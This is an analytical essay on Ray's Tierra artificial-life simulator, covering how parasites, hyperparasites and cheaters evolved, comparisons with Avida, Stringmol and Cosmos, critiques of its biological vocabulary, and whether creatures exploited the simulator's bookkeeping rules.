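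One of these details, described in MacTierra's *Differences from Tierra*, is that its registers hold addresses as distances from the creature's own beginning, whereas Tierra's hold absolute positions in the soup. MacTierra's registers start at zero, so a newborn already has its own address and can sometimes do without the code for finding it. Ray's hyperparasites and cheaters both worked by making a processor record the wrong creature's address, so this difference might well affect how easily they evolve. Fraser considered its evolutionary consequences unclear and suggested that he might later publish data from both programs under similar settings, but he gave no such comparison there. MacTierra is therefore better evidence that someone can rebuild Tierra from Ray's papers than that the arms race recurs.

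Hickinbotham and Stepney (2015), in *Environmental bias forces parasitism in Tierra*, used version 6.02 of Ray's own program and identified four sources of bias in how its creatures evolved. They compared runs in the original configuration with runs in which they had removed three of the biases. They found that the original innovations, which they listed as self-optimisation and parasitism, persisted.

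This is fairly direct evidence that parasites do not depend on one particular configuration. It also qualifies the paper's title, since parasites still appeared without three of the four biases. The result does not extend to hyperparasites, social creatures or cheaters, which Hickinbotham and Stepney did not list among the innovations.

Russell Standish, in *Tierra's missing neutrality* (2004), found indirect signs of parasites in three more datasets. Each covered about a billion instructions and had only one source of variation switched on: background mutation, copying errors or flawed execution. Together they contained about 355,000 genotypes.

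Standish studied neutral mutations, which change a creature's code but not its behaviour. He compared how often they occurred with how many were possible. They were much rarer than he expected among daughters that went on to reproduce. He attributed this to competition between hosts and parasites. Parasites multiply until hosts are scarce, so a new variant that behaves just like the existing parasites will often have no host within reach.

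To test this explanation, Standish built a separate model with 100 organisms, in which parasites reproduced twice as fast as hosts, but only when next to a host. Neutral variants were rarer than expected among the model's parasites across a wide range of settings. The explanation can therefore work in principle, but Standish did not report the shortage separately for parasites and hosts in Tierra, which would have been a more direct test.

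His method would probably have missed cheaters. He classified genotypes by testing them in pairs, because he considered interactions among three or more creatures very rare. The cheater 0027aab needs a social creature on each side, so testing it with only one would not reveal its behaviour. If three-way interactions were rare in these runs, cheaters of this kind cannot have been common.

### Which design choices made parasites possible?

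A parasite needs another program whose copying code works, a way to reach that code, and permission to run it. Several features of Tierra met these needs.

Tierra's write protection kept the hosts' code intact. In an earlier system, Core World, programs could overwrite one another. Ofria and Wilke describe in *Avida* how Steen Rasmussen designed it in 1990 by modifying Core War so that the copy command sometimes wrote a random instruction. The programs seemed to evolve at first, but they soon began copying code into each other until no working self-copier survived.

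Permission to run a neighbour's code was just as important. Programs in Cosmos could not read one another's code. They could exchange messages of arbitrary bits and interpret them in any way, but no such communication evolved in the 19 runs. Taylor and Hallam noted that their programs therefore interacted less than Tierra's, where parasites ran other creatures' code.

Cosmos differed from Tierra in other ways, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of this one feature. Its programs lived on a 40 by 40 grid and had to collect energy to execute their instructions, and they died if they ran short of it.

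Tierra's own settings allow a cleaner test of how far parasitism depended on the design. According to Ray's documentation, an experimenter could recompile the program with execution protection and then stop creatures from running code in memory that belonged to others. The experimenter would also have to protect free memory, or parasites could still use the copying code of dead hosts. Ray described these settings but did not report a run that used them.

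Avida, another system based on Tierra, prevented this kind of parasitism. Chris Adami began working with Tierra in 1992, giving creatures extra processor time when they solved simple mathematical problems such as adding two numbers. Some creatures evolved to do simple tasks, but according to Ofria and Wilke, Adami found Tierra limiting for studying evolution. He developed Avida with Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown in 1993.

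Each Avida program has its own circular memory, so when the processor reaches the last instruction, it continues from the first. In Tierra, a pointer could move past the end of one creature and into the next, as it did in the social creatures. Avida's design therefore rules out the ways Tierra's social creatures and cheaters worked, as well as parasites that run a neighbour's copying code.

Researchers later added parasites to Avida and found that hosts that evolved alongside them tended to become more diverse. This is consistent with Ray's experiment in which more host sizes survived when 0045aaa was present. But the researchers had built in a way for parasites to infect hosts, so the results concern the effects of parasites, not their origin.

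#### How far a parasite could search

A search limit shorter than Ray's usual 200 to 400 instructions would have made parasites rarer, but any limit short enough to exclude them would also have stopped the ancestor from reproducing.

This follows from the ancestor's program listing. The ancestor's longest search within its own code is for its end marker, 53 steps from where the search starts. A 0045aaa directly before an ancestor has to search only 51 steps to find the ancestor's copy procedure, while one directly after it has to search 64. Any empty space between the two adds to these distances.

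| Search limit | Largest gap if the host lies after the parasite | Largest gap if the host lies before the parasite |
|---|---|---|
| 53, the shortest that the ancestor can use | 2 | out of reach |
| 80, the ancestor's length | 29 | 16 |
| 400, five times the ancestor's length | 349 | 336 |

With a limit of 53, a parasite would need a host almost touching it on one particular side, so most parasites would probably be born in the wrong place. With a limit of 400, they could use any of several neighbours, even with other creatures in between. The wide limit therefore probably helped parasites become common, though they were possible without it.

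#### Code that was easy to borrow

The ancestor's copy procedure restores the caller's registers and then returns to the point of the call. This keeps the program orderly but also lets another program use the code without any adjustment.

Ray split the ancestor by hand into two programs, of 46 and 64 instructions, that depended on each other, showing how easily it could be divided. For two later instruction sets, he distributed parasites that he had made by hand from the new ancestors. These parasites suggest that programs could borrow code in other machine languages too, but not that parasites would evolve there without help.

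A host with a different layout might have been much harder to exploit. The evolved creature 0022abn, for example, has no separate copy procedure and measures itself again after every copy. If a parasite's processor entered 0022abn's copy loop, it would probably end up copying 0022abn, much as a hyperparasite's victim copies the hyperparasite. Selection for shorter code could therefore have made hosts resistant even if parasites had no effect on which hosts survived.

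Tierra's operating system also carries out part of reproduction. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) distinguishes copying a description from constructing what it describes, and notes that some replicators mainly copy and leave construction to the host system. In Tierra, the divide instruction gives the daughter a processor regardless of whose code copied it. If creatures had to build their daughters' processors, a parasite would have to borrow or carry code for that as well.

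The slicer mattered too, because 0045aaa could outpace the ancestor only under settings that favoured small creatures. A size-neutral soup could still contain parasites, but they would need an advantage other than being short.

### Parasites among programs that copy each other

Parasites also appeared in Stringmol, a system with a different kind of replicator. Its programs are strings of instructions, and when two strings bind, the code that runs can copy one of them. A replicator therefore depends on others to copy it, whereas a host in Tierra copies itself. A parasite in Stringmol is a string that a replicator can copy but that cannot copy the replicator in return.

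Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, ran Stringmol 20 times on a grid where strings could bind only to their neighbours. They started each run with hand-written replicators of 65 instructions. Short parasites appeared almost at once, and the populations died out in 12 runs. The other eight lasted the full two million time steps.

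Parasites were probably so much more dangerous in Stringmol because its programs reproduce differently. A Tierran host surrounded by parasites can still copy itself if it gets memory and processor time, but a Stringmol replicator needs another string to copy it, and parasites can't. In the team's earlier experiments without a grid, any string could meet any other, and populations quickly died out. On the grid, some patches of replicators could survive out of the parasites' reach.

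The surviving replicators evolved defences. In a run that the team examined closely, replicators began to overwrite themselves with their own code before copying the other string. The contents did not change, but the extra work delayed every copy, including copies of parasites. This reduced the parasites' relative advantage. If a replicator takes time *a* to copy and a parasite takes a shorter time *b*, adding the same delay *d* to both changes the ratio of their copying times from:

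*a* / *b*

to:

(*a* + *d*) / (*b* + *d*)

The second ratio is closer to one, so a slower replicator could do better than a faster one among parasites, even though it would do worse without them.

Later replicators could distinguish parasites from copies of themselves. By 680,000 time steps, the main replicator bound to parasites but no longer copied them. Parasites had nearly disappeared by 1.5 million steps but had returned by the end of the run. Hickinbotham and colleagues found that when parasites became rare, replicators could lose their complicated defences and become shorter, which let new parasites invade.

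These new parasites kept arising from mutated replicators rather than from improved versions of older parasites. In Tierra, by contrast, 0051aao descended directly from 0045aaa and could live on a host that had resisted its parent. Stringmol therefore supports the general expectation that parasites arise easily and provoke defences, but not the sequence Ray found. None of the defences described here involves taking over a parasite's processor, which Tierra's hyperparasites did.

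### Self-copying programs from random code

All the systems discussed so far began with a self-copying program that someone had written, but more recent experiments did not. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled several simulated environments with random programs that could interact and modify themselves. They set no explicit goal, yet self-copying programs tended to arise, even without background mutation.

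The choice of language still mattered. In one very simple language, self-copying programs were possible, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had not seen any arise. This confirms that a behaviour can be possible under a system's rules and still be too hard to reach by chance. A behaviour missing from Cosmos or MacTierra could therefore be either impossible there or too hard to reach.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), programs also began as random code, but ones that solved polynomial problems got to interact more often. Over a million rounds, self-copying and problem-solving consistently emerged together. Programs could overwrite one another, so one that solved its problem but couldn't copy itself always lost its place to one that could.

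Overwriting is therefore not always fatal to a population of self-copying programs, despite what happened in Core World. Tierra's write protection may have been necessary for Ray's ancestor and machine language, even if it is not necessary in general. These experiments also show that self-copying programs can arise without a hand-written ancestor. They do not test whether such programs would then evolve parasites, hyperparasites and cheaters in the order Ray observed.

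### When the novelty ran out

In 1991, Ray described evolution in Tierra as open-ended, a term researchers use for evolution that keeps producing new kinds of things. In *immunity* (1996), he wrote that parasites generally returned after hosts became immune, and that the two then took turns gaining the advantage. This sounds like an arms race that could continue indefinitely.

Drawing on Ray's own publications, Taylor (2014) reported in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* that every run of Tierra eventually produced only neutral new variations, which neither helped nor harmed reproduction.

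Standish's *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* (1999) describes a 24-hour run that produced 1,660 genotypes. He discarded every second one and found only 103 distinct kinds of behaviour among the rest. He noted that Tierra produced most of its diversity early, so collecting larger samples became increasingly hard. These were interim results from one run, but they fit Taylor's description.

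In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2002), Standish measured complexity in a size-neutral run, where creatures did not have to stay short to compete. They became longer but no more complex. A program can gain instructions that don't change what it does, so the long creatures Ray saw in his own size-neutral runs are not in themselves evidence of continuing innovation.

Hosts and parasites could continue an arms race after they had stopped evolving anything new. Hosts might evolve a defence, lose it when parasites became rare and evolve it again when the parasites returned, much as happened in Stringmol. Ray's description of alternating advantage is compatible with both this kind of cycle and steady improvement.

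Experimenters should be able to tell these apart. Ray's software saved the code of successful creatures and let the user inject a saved creature into a running soup, so parasites from early in a run could be tested against hosts from much later. The old parasites should fail if the hosts had steadily improved, but sometimes succeed if the hosts had been losing and regaining the same defence.

Taylor argued that Tierra's machine language limited the interactions that could evolve. A program could search for a place in a neighbour's code and read or run what it found there, but many other conceivable interactions were impossible. This fits Ray's run well, where parasites, hyperparasites, social creatures and cheaters all depended on a processor running code outside its own creature. They differed mainly in where the instruction pointer went next and whose address and size ended up in the registers,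 so the number of useful variations may be limited.

Taylor concluded in his doctoral thesis, *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life* (1999), that systems like Tierra and Cosmos needed a better theory behind their design, including which environments and interactions open-ended evolution requires. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) offers one possible part of such a theory. It discusses Tierra and Avida under the heading of "complexity saturation" and presents a predator-prey model in which complexity keeps growing. It attributes this growth to mutation rules that work the same way however complex an organism becomes.

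Tierra's populations were also small. A normal soup held about 375 adult ancestors, while Taylor cited a median estimate that a wild species needs about 5,000 individuals to survive over the long term. He cautioned against applying that figure directly to simulated worlds. He accepted that larger populations and longer runs might produce more, but he thought the design of these systems also had more fundamental problems.

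## Do the words "parasite" and "cheater" describe the programs or interpret them?

In Tierra, a parasite copies itself by running another creature's code on its own processor. In Stringmol, a parasite is a string that others copy but that can't copy them in return. The mechanisms differ, and researchers compare them partly because they share a name. Ray took "parasite" and most of his other names from ecology, and he could usually say exactly what a creature's code had to do to qualify for each. But the names also carry ideas from biology and everyday speech, and in the 1990s a literary critic and an anthropologist both argued that such language shaped what people saw in artificial life.

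### Sorting creatures by their code

Ray classified his creatures mostly by whether they could reproduce alone or only alongside others. The parasite 0045aaa can't multiply when it is alone in a soup, but it can alongside ancestors. The hyperparasite 0080gai can multiply either way, and the social creature 0061acg multiplies only alongside creatures like itself. Anyone who runs these creatures with mutation turned off should get the same results, whether or not they agree with the names.

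A finer test follows one processor through a copy loop and asks whose loop it is running and whose genome it is copying. Ray's runs produced all four combinations:

| | Copies its own creature's genome | Copies another creature's genome |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs its own creature's copy loop** | An ancestor | A social creature whose pointer has passed through a cheater |
| **Runs another creature's copy loop** | A parasite beside an ancestor | A parasite beside a hyperparasite, after its first daughter |

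Neither question mentions biology. This is a strong argument that Ray's terms are descriptive, since each stands for a statement about pointers and registers that is either true or false. But it doesn't show that the names are apt, because biologists define most of these terms by effects rather than by mechanism.

### Do the biological definitions fit?

In biology, a parasite benefits at its host's expense, usually while living in or on it. A commensal benefits without helping or harming its partner. A hyperparasite is a parasite of another parasite, such as a wasp that lays its eggs in the larva of another parasitic wasp. In research on cooperation, a cheater benefits from what others contribute without contributing its own share. For example, many yeast cells release an enzyme that breaks down table sugar outside the cell. Mutants that don't make the enzyme still feed on the resulting sugars,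 and biologists call them cheaters without implying that they intend to cheat.

By these definitions, 0045aaa is a commensal, since it harms its hosts only by competing with them. Ray partly accepted this when he called such creatures "obligate commensal parasites".

Ray also called 0045aaa a "metabolic parasite". The term makes sense if the host's code is like a cell's enzymes, and he compared machine instructions to amino acids because they are "chemically active". But he treated processor time as the energy of the Tierran world, and 0045aaa uses only its own processor time. In Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), he compared parasites and hyperparasites to a virus that uses a cell's machinery to copy itself. But a virus also uses the cell's energy and materials, so the comparison overstates what 0045aaa takes.

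The hyperparasite 0080gai harms the parasite, which can copy itself only once before its processor starts making hyperparasites. But 0080gai is itself the parasite's host, whereas a biological hyperparasite is normally a third organism added to an existing host and parasite. 0080gai is more like a Venus flytrap, which can live without insects but gains from those that land on it.

"Cheater" fits 0027aab surprisingly well. Social creatures depend on a template in a neighbour's tail, and the cheater benefits when a pointer passes through that template. The cheater must not have the same template at its own end, because otherwise its neighbour's backward search would stop there, the pointer would run straight into the neighbour, and the neighbour would copy itself as usual. The cheater therefore depends on not contributing what the social creatures contribute. It also takes its neighbour's processor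 time, so the biological definition of a parasite fits 0027aab better than it fits 0045aaa.

The word "social" fits less closely. Biologists usually call a trait cooperative only if it evolved at least partly because it helps others, and a social creature's tail may help its neighbour only by accident.

### Hayles on the story of Tierra

In *Narratives of Artificial Life*, a chapter of her *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles examined how Ray and others described Tierra. She had talked with Ray at the Santa Fe Institute. She argued that in these accounts the program's operations, its author's intentions and human-like interpretations of it were "so interwoven that it is impossible to separate them".

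She contrasted Ray with Richard Dawkins, whose book *The Selfish Gene* describes genes as if they had human aims. Dawkins, she wrote, was attributing human strategies to things that already existed. In her view, the analogy with life was part of Tierra from the start, because Ray built the system wanting lifelike evolution to occur in it, and names such as "ancestor" and "daughter cell" expressed that purpose.

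Hayles also objected to talk of the creatures' behaviour. She argued that a creature in Tierra is its code and has no separate body that the code produces, so strictly it executes instructions, and only organisms behave. Calling this "behaviour" encourages people to think of the creatures as independent agents with purposes. A 1992 Santa Fe Institute video went further, showing the creatures as solid bodies that resembled stylized ants, and the reaper as a death's head. Hayles pointed out that the program's actual output was bar graphs of creature sizes, and that people found the "strategies" by studying the code afterwards.

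This last point weakens her claim that the story and the program are inseparable. If Ray found the strategies by reading code, other people can read the same code and describe it without the story, as the table above does. Her point about purposes is stronger, and her own summary of Tierra illustrates it when she writes that hyperparasites "wait for parasites to invade them". But 0080gai copies itself whether or not a parasite is nearby, and the only thing that enters it is an instruction pointer.

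Her claim about the design resembles a doubt some scientists had. In *Life, but not as we know it*, a newspaper article about Tierra, Highfield (1993) quoted the Oxford ecologist Robert May, who had "slight reservations" about whether Ray had inadvertently built his conclusions into the program. Ray replied that he wasn't clever enough to have built in such a rich ecology, and denied designing the ancestor so that its mutants would produce one.

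Both could be right. Ray may not have planned any particular parasite, but he gave Tierra mothers, daughters, death and competition for resources, all of which ecologists study. He wrote that the operating system and instruction set would determine which relationships between creatures were possible. His examples were predator and prey, parasite and host, and mutualism, in which both partners benefit.

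### Helmreich's fieldwork and Ray's reply

The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich also went to the Santa Fe Institute, but to study the researchers. His dissertation, *Anthropology Inside and Outside the Looking-Glass Worlds of Artificial Life* (1995), describes fieldwork among a group of mostly biologists, computer scientists and physicists. He found that they thought of life as a property of how matter is organized, which made it reasonable to look for life in a computer.

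They did not all agree about what they had found. One told Helmreich that self-copying programs resembled organisms so closely that it was perverse to call the resemblance an analogy. Hayles quotes another as saying that whether the programs were alive was "in the eye of the beholder".

In *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), Helmreich argued that researchers' ideas about gender, kinship, race, economics and religion influenced the artificial worlds they made. Masoud Yazdani summarized the result as "culturally particular details" copied into new creations in his Times Higher Education review, *Scientists who need to get ALife* (1999).

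One of Helmreich's examples was "seed", a word Ray used for Tierra's first program. Helmreich argued that "seed" and "ancestor" encouraged people to see the program as a life form whose potential was about to unfold. He also connected "seed" with an old religious image of creation in which an active male seed brings passive soil to life.

Ray had read an earlier draft, and the book includes his reply, which the computer scientist Susan Stepney (2001) quoted at length in a review of *Silicon Second Nature*. Ray complained that Helmreich had forced his subjects into a political story of his own and "never learned the meaning of 'seed' which is in my mind". He also cited another anthropologist's view that researchers' language is a poor guide to their psychology.

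Ray's reply is fair about his own intentions. Programmers routinely use "seed" for the number that starts a random number generator, without thinking of procreation. But a word can influence readers in ways its author didn't intend, so the reply doesn't settle whether "seed" made Tierra seem more alive than it was.

Stepney, who later studied digital parasites with Hickinbotham, largely sided with Ray. She wrote that scientists often borrow everyday words playfully, and that physicists who talk about "strange" quarks don't mean it literally. She also thought Helmreich's criticisms were hard to escape, because he faulted one model of reproduction for reflecting its authors' heterosexual assumptions and another for leaving sex out. She accepted that culture influences the choice of metaphor, but would have preferred a book about how such biases affected what researchers studied, what their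 models assumed and how they interpreted results.

Seeing what changes when a word is replaced is a better test of Ray's vocabulary than the history of the word "seed". Replacing "seed program" with "first program" would change none of Ray's results. "Parasite" and "keystone" have more influence because they suggest causes.

The institute's reaction was harsher than Stepney's. According to Hayles, its administrators withdrew an early version of Helmreich's work, which they had published as a working paper, saying it was unscientific and misrepresented their research. The paper compared belief in living programs with the beliefs of Trobriand Islanders. Relations seem to have improved later. In *Life Is a Verb*, an essay in the field's journal, *Artificial Life*, Helmreich described cultural studies of the subject as moving from critique towards conversation.

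### "What we see is what we know"

Ray had raised part of this problem. He wrote that trained biologists would tend to view synthetic life in terms they already knew. As an ecologist and evolutionist, he had seen familiar ecological and evolutionary properties in his soups, and he expected biologists from other fields to see other things. He concluded, "It seems that what we see is what we know", and thought it would take longer to appreciate what was unique about the creatures.

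He also argued that familiar ecological types might appear among programs, because unrelated animals often evolve into similar types, such as the grey wolf and the marsupial Tasmanian wolf. He warned that such comparisons had to be very broad, because the programs were far simpler than any modern organism.

Either convergence or the observer's training could explain why an ecologist who looks into the soup finds parasites. To test between these explanations, researchers could record which processors run which code and copy which genomes, then ask people with no training in ecology to group the results. If their groups matched Ray's types, his background would be a less likely explanation for those types. Any type they recognized that he had not named might be one of the unique properties he expected to miss.

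Ray himself suggested one such alternative view, writing that the interactions could be seen as optimization techniques for parallel programming, in which many processors work at once. His example was the sharing of code fragments. One ancestor and three 0045aaa parasites take up 215 places in memory, a third less than the 320 that four ancestors need, because the parasites use the ancestor's copy procedure. A programmer would call that procedure a shared subroutine and consider the saving good design.

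The programmer and the ecologist would agree about every step the processors take, but the programmer would ask how much memory the whole system uses, while the ecologist would ask which creatures leave more descendants. Ray acknowledged that the programming view was limited because most interactions in Tierra were adversarial. He thought a model in which many cells cooperated on one problem was more promising for large applications.

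### How the press told it

Journalists added moral judgements, as in the Messenger headline saying that the organisms had evolved into "cheaters, freeloaders, good neighbors". Some of the judgement came from Ray, who told the magazine that a parasite was like someone reading a newspaper over your shoulder, while a hyperparasite was like a neighbour stealing your electricity. These comparisons are loaded, but they capture the difference between using another program's code and taking its processor time.

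Levy went further, calling the period of social creatures a "utopian scenario" and describing hyperparasites as turning from "victim to victimizer". He also wrote that hyperparasites constantly examined themselves to see whether parasites were present and attacked when they found one, which made them sound more sophisticated than they were. The hyperparasite 0080gai examines itself after every copy, but only to find its own address and length. It has no code for detecting a parasite.

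### What remains without the biological words

Everything that Ray counted or read directly from the code can be restated in neutral terms. For example, the numbers of 0045aaa and 0080aaa rise and fall in turn. After a processor passes through 0080gai's measuring code, it copies 0080gai. Programs that depended on others' copy procedures disappeared from the run in which programs like 0080gai spread.

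His explanations are more open to question. "Keystone parasite" implies that 0045aaa preserved variety by holding back the strongest hosts, but the result itself is only that more host sizes survived in the run with the parasite. "Sociality" suggests that relatedness was a cause, but there is less reason to assume this if the finding is described only as a jump that lands in a neighbour's tail.

The claim that digital evolution produced the same ecological types as life on Earth is the one that depends most on the vocabulary. In neutral terms, programs that could run one another's code evolved to do so, and some gained other programs' processor time. That is still a striking result, but it might reflect shared memory more than life in general. To support the broader claim, experimenters would have to measure how each type affects its partner's reproduction. By that measure, the best-known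 parasite, 0045aaa, would probably count as a commensal.

Ray's claim to have created life depends less on these names. He considered a system living if it replicated itself and was capable of open-ended evolution. Tierra's programs replicate themselves whatever they are called. It is doubtful that Tierra meets the second condition, because its evolution eventually stopped producing novelty.

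## Which behaviours were intended, and which exploited the simulator's bookkeeping?

Ray wanted his creatures to exploit one another and expected them to exploit the operating system too, but he did not plan any of the behaviours described so far. The operating system follows bookkeeping rules to record a creature's size, allot its time, grant it memory and decide when it dies. Ray had purposes for particular bookkeeping rules, and a creature could defeat those purposes. Whether a behaviour counts as intended therefore depends on whether we compare it with his hopes for the whole system or with his purpose for one rule.

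### What Ray hoped for

Ray wrote that synthetic life should evolve "structures or processes that were not designed-in or preconceived by the creator". A behaviour he had planned would not have met this standard, but he could still want a kind of outcome without having a specific example in mind.

Thomas Ray, who designed Tierra, wrote that freely evolving creatures would discover "means of mutual exploitation" that people would never think of. He considered this an advantage over simulators that select programs by a fixed formula. Parasites, hyperparasites and cheaters all fit his description.

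Ray also made a broader prediction about the operating system, which would govern how programs communicated, obtained memory and shared processor time: "Algorithms will evolve so as to exploit these features to their advantage". This is the best evidence that he would have included 0072etq, the creature that doubled its memory claim, among the outcomes he wanted. But "exploit" can simply mean "use", as it does in ecology, and in that sense the ancestor exploits the memory rules whenever it requests room for a daughter. The remark doesn't show whether Ray also expected creatures to use the rules in ways that defeated their purpose.

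Ray published both statements after he had seen parasites evolve, so hindsight may have influenced them. He also distributed an essay he had written before Tierra first ran. Ray (1998) says in *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* that he edited the essay slightly after the first runs and had not changed it since 2 February 1990. He described it as showing the thinking that led to the program, so it should be a better guide to what he expected in advance.

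Ray had two larger aims. One was to set off a growth in diversity and complexity like the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animals appeared more than 500 million years ago. The other was to put digital evolution to practical use by inserting pieces of useful software into creatures and rewarding the creatures with processor time according to how well that software worked. When he wrote about these aims, he had tried only natural selection among what he called "wild" algorithms, which did no useful work.

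### Cariani's account of emergence

Ray used Peter Cariani's definition of emergence to argue that Tierra produced something new. In this definition, an observer starts with a model of how they expect a system to behave. If the system evolves until the model no longer describes it, something has emerged relative to that model.

Cariani's dissertation, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions* (1989), examined how symbols acquire new functions in organisms, scientific models and devices that learn. It used three categories from semiotics, the study of signs: syntactics, semantics and pragmatics. Ray matched each category to something in Tierra:

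| Category | What it covers for Cariani | Ray's equivalent in Tierra | Ray's example of emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Computation with symbols | Computation in a creature's processor | A creature's code changes |
| Semantic | Measuring the world and acting on it | Finding templates, copying instructions and allocating memory | A template comes to mark the middle of a creature |
| Pragmatic | The criteria that control selection | Fitness functions that depend on the creatures themselves | Creatures begin to exploit one another |

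The semantic example comes from the creatures that had no end marker and found their length by doubling the distance to a template. Ray argued that this calculation showed what the template meant to them. Doubling gives the right length only if the template lies halfway along the genome, so the template "means" the middle.

Ray illustrated pragmatic emergence, which he considered the hardest kind to achieve, with marine algae living before there were any animals to eat them. Their success depends partly on how efficiently they turn sunlight and nutrients into new cells. If one kind of alga begins to engulf others, its success also depends on how well it catches and digests them, and theirs on how well they avoid it. Selection now acts on characteristics that made no difference before. Ray thought the same happened in Tierra when parasites appeared and hosts evolved defences.

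Ray acknowledged that he could not apply Cariani's analysis exactly, because Cariani was writing about robots, whose sensors connect symbols to the physical world. Tierra has no such connection, so Ray treated the soup as its physical world and the processors as the location of its symbols. This works well for templates, which exist as code in the soup and as addresses in a register, but less well for the operating system's records. A creature's recorded size can determine how long its processor runs, yet that record is neither code in the soup nor a number in the creature's registers.

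Doubled memory is a case of semantic emergence by Ray's own standard, because a number in the program has taken on a new meaning. When the ancestor requests memory, its cx register holds the length of its genome. In 0072etq, the same register holds twice the length of its own genome, and the copy loop subtracts two for every instruction it copies.

0072etq performs 36 extra subtractions for every daughter, but more than makes up the time by receiving longer turns. This contradicted Ray's expectation that the simulator's physical environment, in which the slicer gave out processor time "rather uniformly", would favour creatures that needed less time to reproduce.

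An emergent behaviour can still be unwelcome to the experimenter. Ray quoted Cariani's warning that emergent devices would not be useful for our purposes, because "their evaluatory criteria might well diverge" from ours. That divergence was acceptable in Ray's ecological research, where he wanted to see what criteria would evolve, but not in his plan for useful software. If he had rewarded creatures with processor time for sorting lists while still giving longer turns to larger creatures, a creature could have gained time by claiming spare memory without sorting any better.

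### Can anything cheat a world without an objective?

One could argue that no behaviour in Tierra counts as cheating the simulator, because cheating means breaking a rule or subverting an objective. Ray gave the creatures no objective, and the operating system is part of their physical environment, so they can no more break its rules than an animal can break the law of gravity. On this view, any inherited change that leaves a creature with more descendants is an adaptation, whether the benefit comes from a neighbour's code or from the slicer.

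Tierra set no objective for its creatures, which, as Ray wrote, "invent their own fitness functions". But Ray had goals for the experiment, and a run could fail to meet them. Two of his size-neutral communities died out soon after the dominant creatures grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as genomes became longer, and he suggested that creatures of that size could probably no longer breed true. In one community, the last creatures able to reproduce had sterile offspring.

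Those creatures did not exploit a rule, but the result was still the opposite of the growing diversity Ray wanted. An experiment can also go wrong because creatures evolve to exploit a weakness in a rule, even if nobody gave them an objective.

The comparison between the operating system and physics is more convincing. Ray listed the operating system, with the memory and the processor, as part of the creatures' "abiotic" (non-living) environment. During a run, its rules apply to every creature and no creature can break them. The later software offered a slicer based on sunlight, in which imaginary photons hit random places in the soup and the creature at each place received a turn. The turn's length depended on how well the code there matched a pattern chosen by the experimenter, which Ray compared to chlorophyll. In the sample settings, matching twice as many instructions made the turn about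 2.8 times as long (2^1.5).

Under this slicer, photons would hit a creature with 72 places in memory twice as often as one with 36, so the extra memory would work like a larger leaf. Few people would call it an exploit when a plant grows bigger leaves, and a defender of 0072etq could argue that claiming more memory is no different when the slicer counts places directly.

Unlike the laws of physics, the slicer had a designer who could revise it when creatures behaved in unwanted ways. Ray's later software limited how much memory a creature could request and set a minimum amount it had to copy before dividing. Ray gave reasons for these limits, which don't affect whether a creature survives but do let an observer ask whether a rule worked as its designer wanted.

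Biologists usually call a trait an adaptation if it spread because it helped its bearers reproduce, so the conclusion that every inherited gain is an adaptation is close to true by definition. Ray did not report how common 0072etq became, but its doubled request and doubled subtraction fit together so well that selection is by far the most likely explanation for them. Natural selection can produce exploits as easily as other traits, so the behaviour could also exploit a bookkeeping rule.

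### What were the slicer and the reaper for?

The main objection to the argument is that particular rules had purposes even if the creatures had none. This objection is strongest for the slicer. Ray defined a creature's size as its allocated memory, but when he explained the slicer, he described turns as proportional to the size of the genome. He seems to have used the recorded size as a stand-in for genome length, which it matched in the ancestor and nearly all the other creatures whose code he described.

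Ray's long runs with the size-neutral setting show that he meant it to remove the reward for size itself, leaving only the benefits of better code. In these runs, he raised the search limit from the usual few hundred instructions to 10,000, so that large creatures could evolve "if there were some algorithmic advantage" in being large.

0072etq occupies 72 places in memory, but its genome has only 36 instructions, and the other 36 places contain leftovers it doesn't use. In a turn of 72 instructions, it can execute each instruction in its genome twice on average, whereas the ancestor can execute each of its 80 instructions once. The slicer is therefore still neutral per place in memory but no longer neutral per instruction in the genome. 0072etq gets the extra time because of its unused places, not because its code is better.

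A reasonable defence of 0072etq is that its record is accurate. The creature holds 72 places, and no other creature can write in them. In a full soup where the other creatures each hold 36 places, it takes up the space of two creatures and receives as much processor time as two. The surviving creatures get the same share of processor time as before, and the only loser is the creature the reaper removed to make room. On this view, 0072etq competes for space and receives more processor time because it holds more space.

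That is a fair description of the ecology, but if Ray had wanted to reward territory, he would have had no reason to describe turns in terms of the genome or to look for algorithmic advantages. The texts suggest that the slicer's rule had a purpose and that 0072etq defeated it.

The evidence of intent is weaker for the reaper. Ray wrote that its queue made "fundamentally flawed" algorithms rise to the top and die. This suggests that he counted errors in order to identify defective code, but he did not explicitly say that he designed the queue for that purpose.

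The error count was an imperfect sign of defective code. A parasite that has lost its last nearby host makes many errors, even though its code has not changed since it was reproducing successfully. This mismatch between the record and what it was meant to measure harms the parasite, and such a mismatch is an exploit only when a creature gains from it.

### Four tests

"Intended" and "exploited" can each mean several things, and it helps to ask about them separately:

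- Did the designer want this kind of outcome?
- Does the gain come from another creature or from the operating system's records?
- Does a recorded quantity differ from what it was supposed to represent?
- Did the designer welcome the result or block it?

The table applies these tests to the main behaviours in Tierra. The last row covers gains that the reaper's rule makes possible, although Ray reported no creature that lived longer this way.

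| Behaviour | Did Ray want this kind of outcome? | Source of the gain | Does a record differ from what it represented? | Ray's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasites | Yes | A host's code, which allows a shorter genome | No | Welcomed |
| Hyperparasites | Yes | Parasites' processor time | Slightly: parasites get credit in the reaper's queue for hyperparasite daughters | Welcomed |
| Social creatures | Yes | Unclear; perhaps neighbours' templates | No | Welcomed |
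| Cheaters | Yes | Social creatures' processor time | Slightly: social creatures get credit for cheater daughters | Welcomed |
| Loop unrolling | Yes | Fewer steps per copy | No | Praised |
| Doubled allocation | Unclear | The record of size | Yes: 72 places for a genome of 36 | Described as an adaptation; a later rule would have stopped it |
| Gains from the reaper's rule | Unclear | The record of errors and successes | Yes, if a creature gets credit without useful copying | No reported case; later rules limited empty and tiny daughters |

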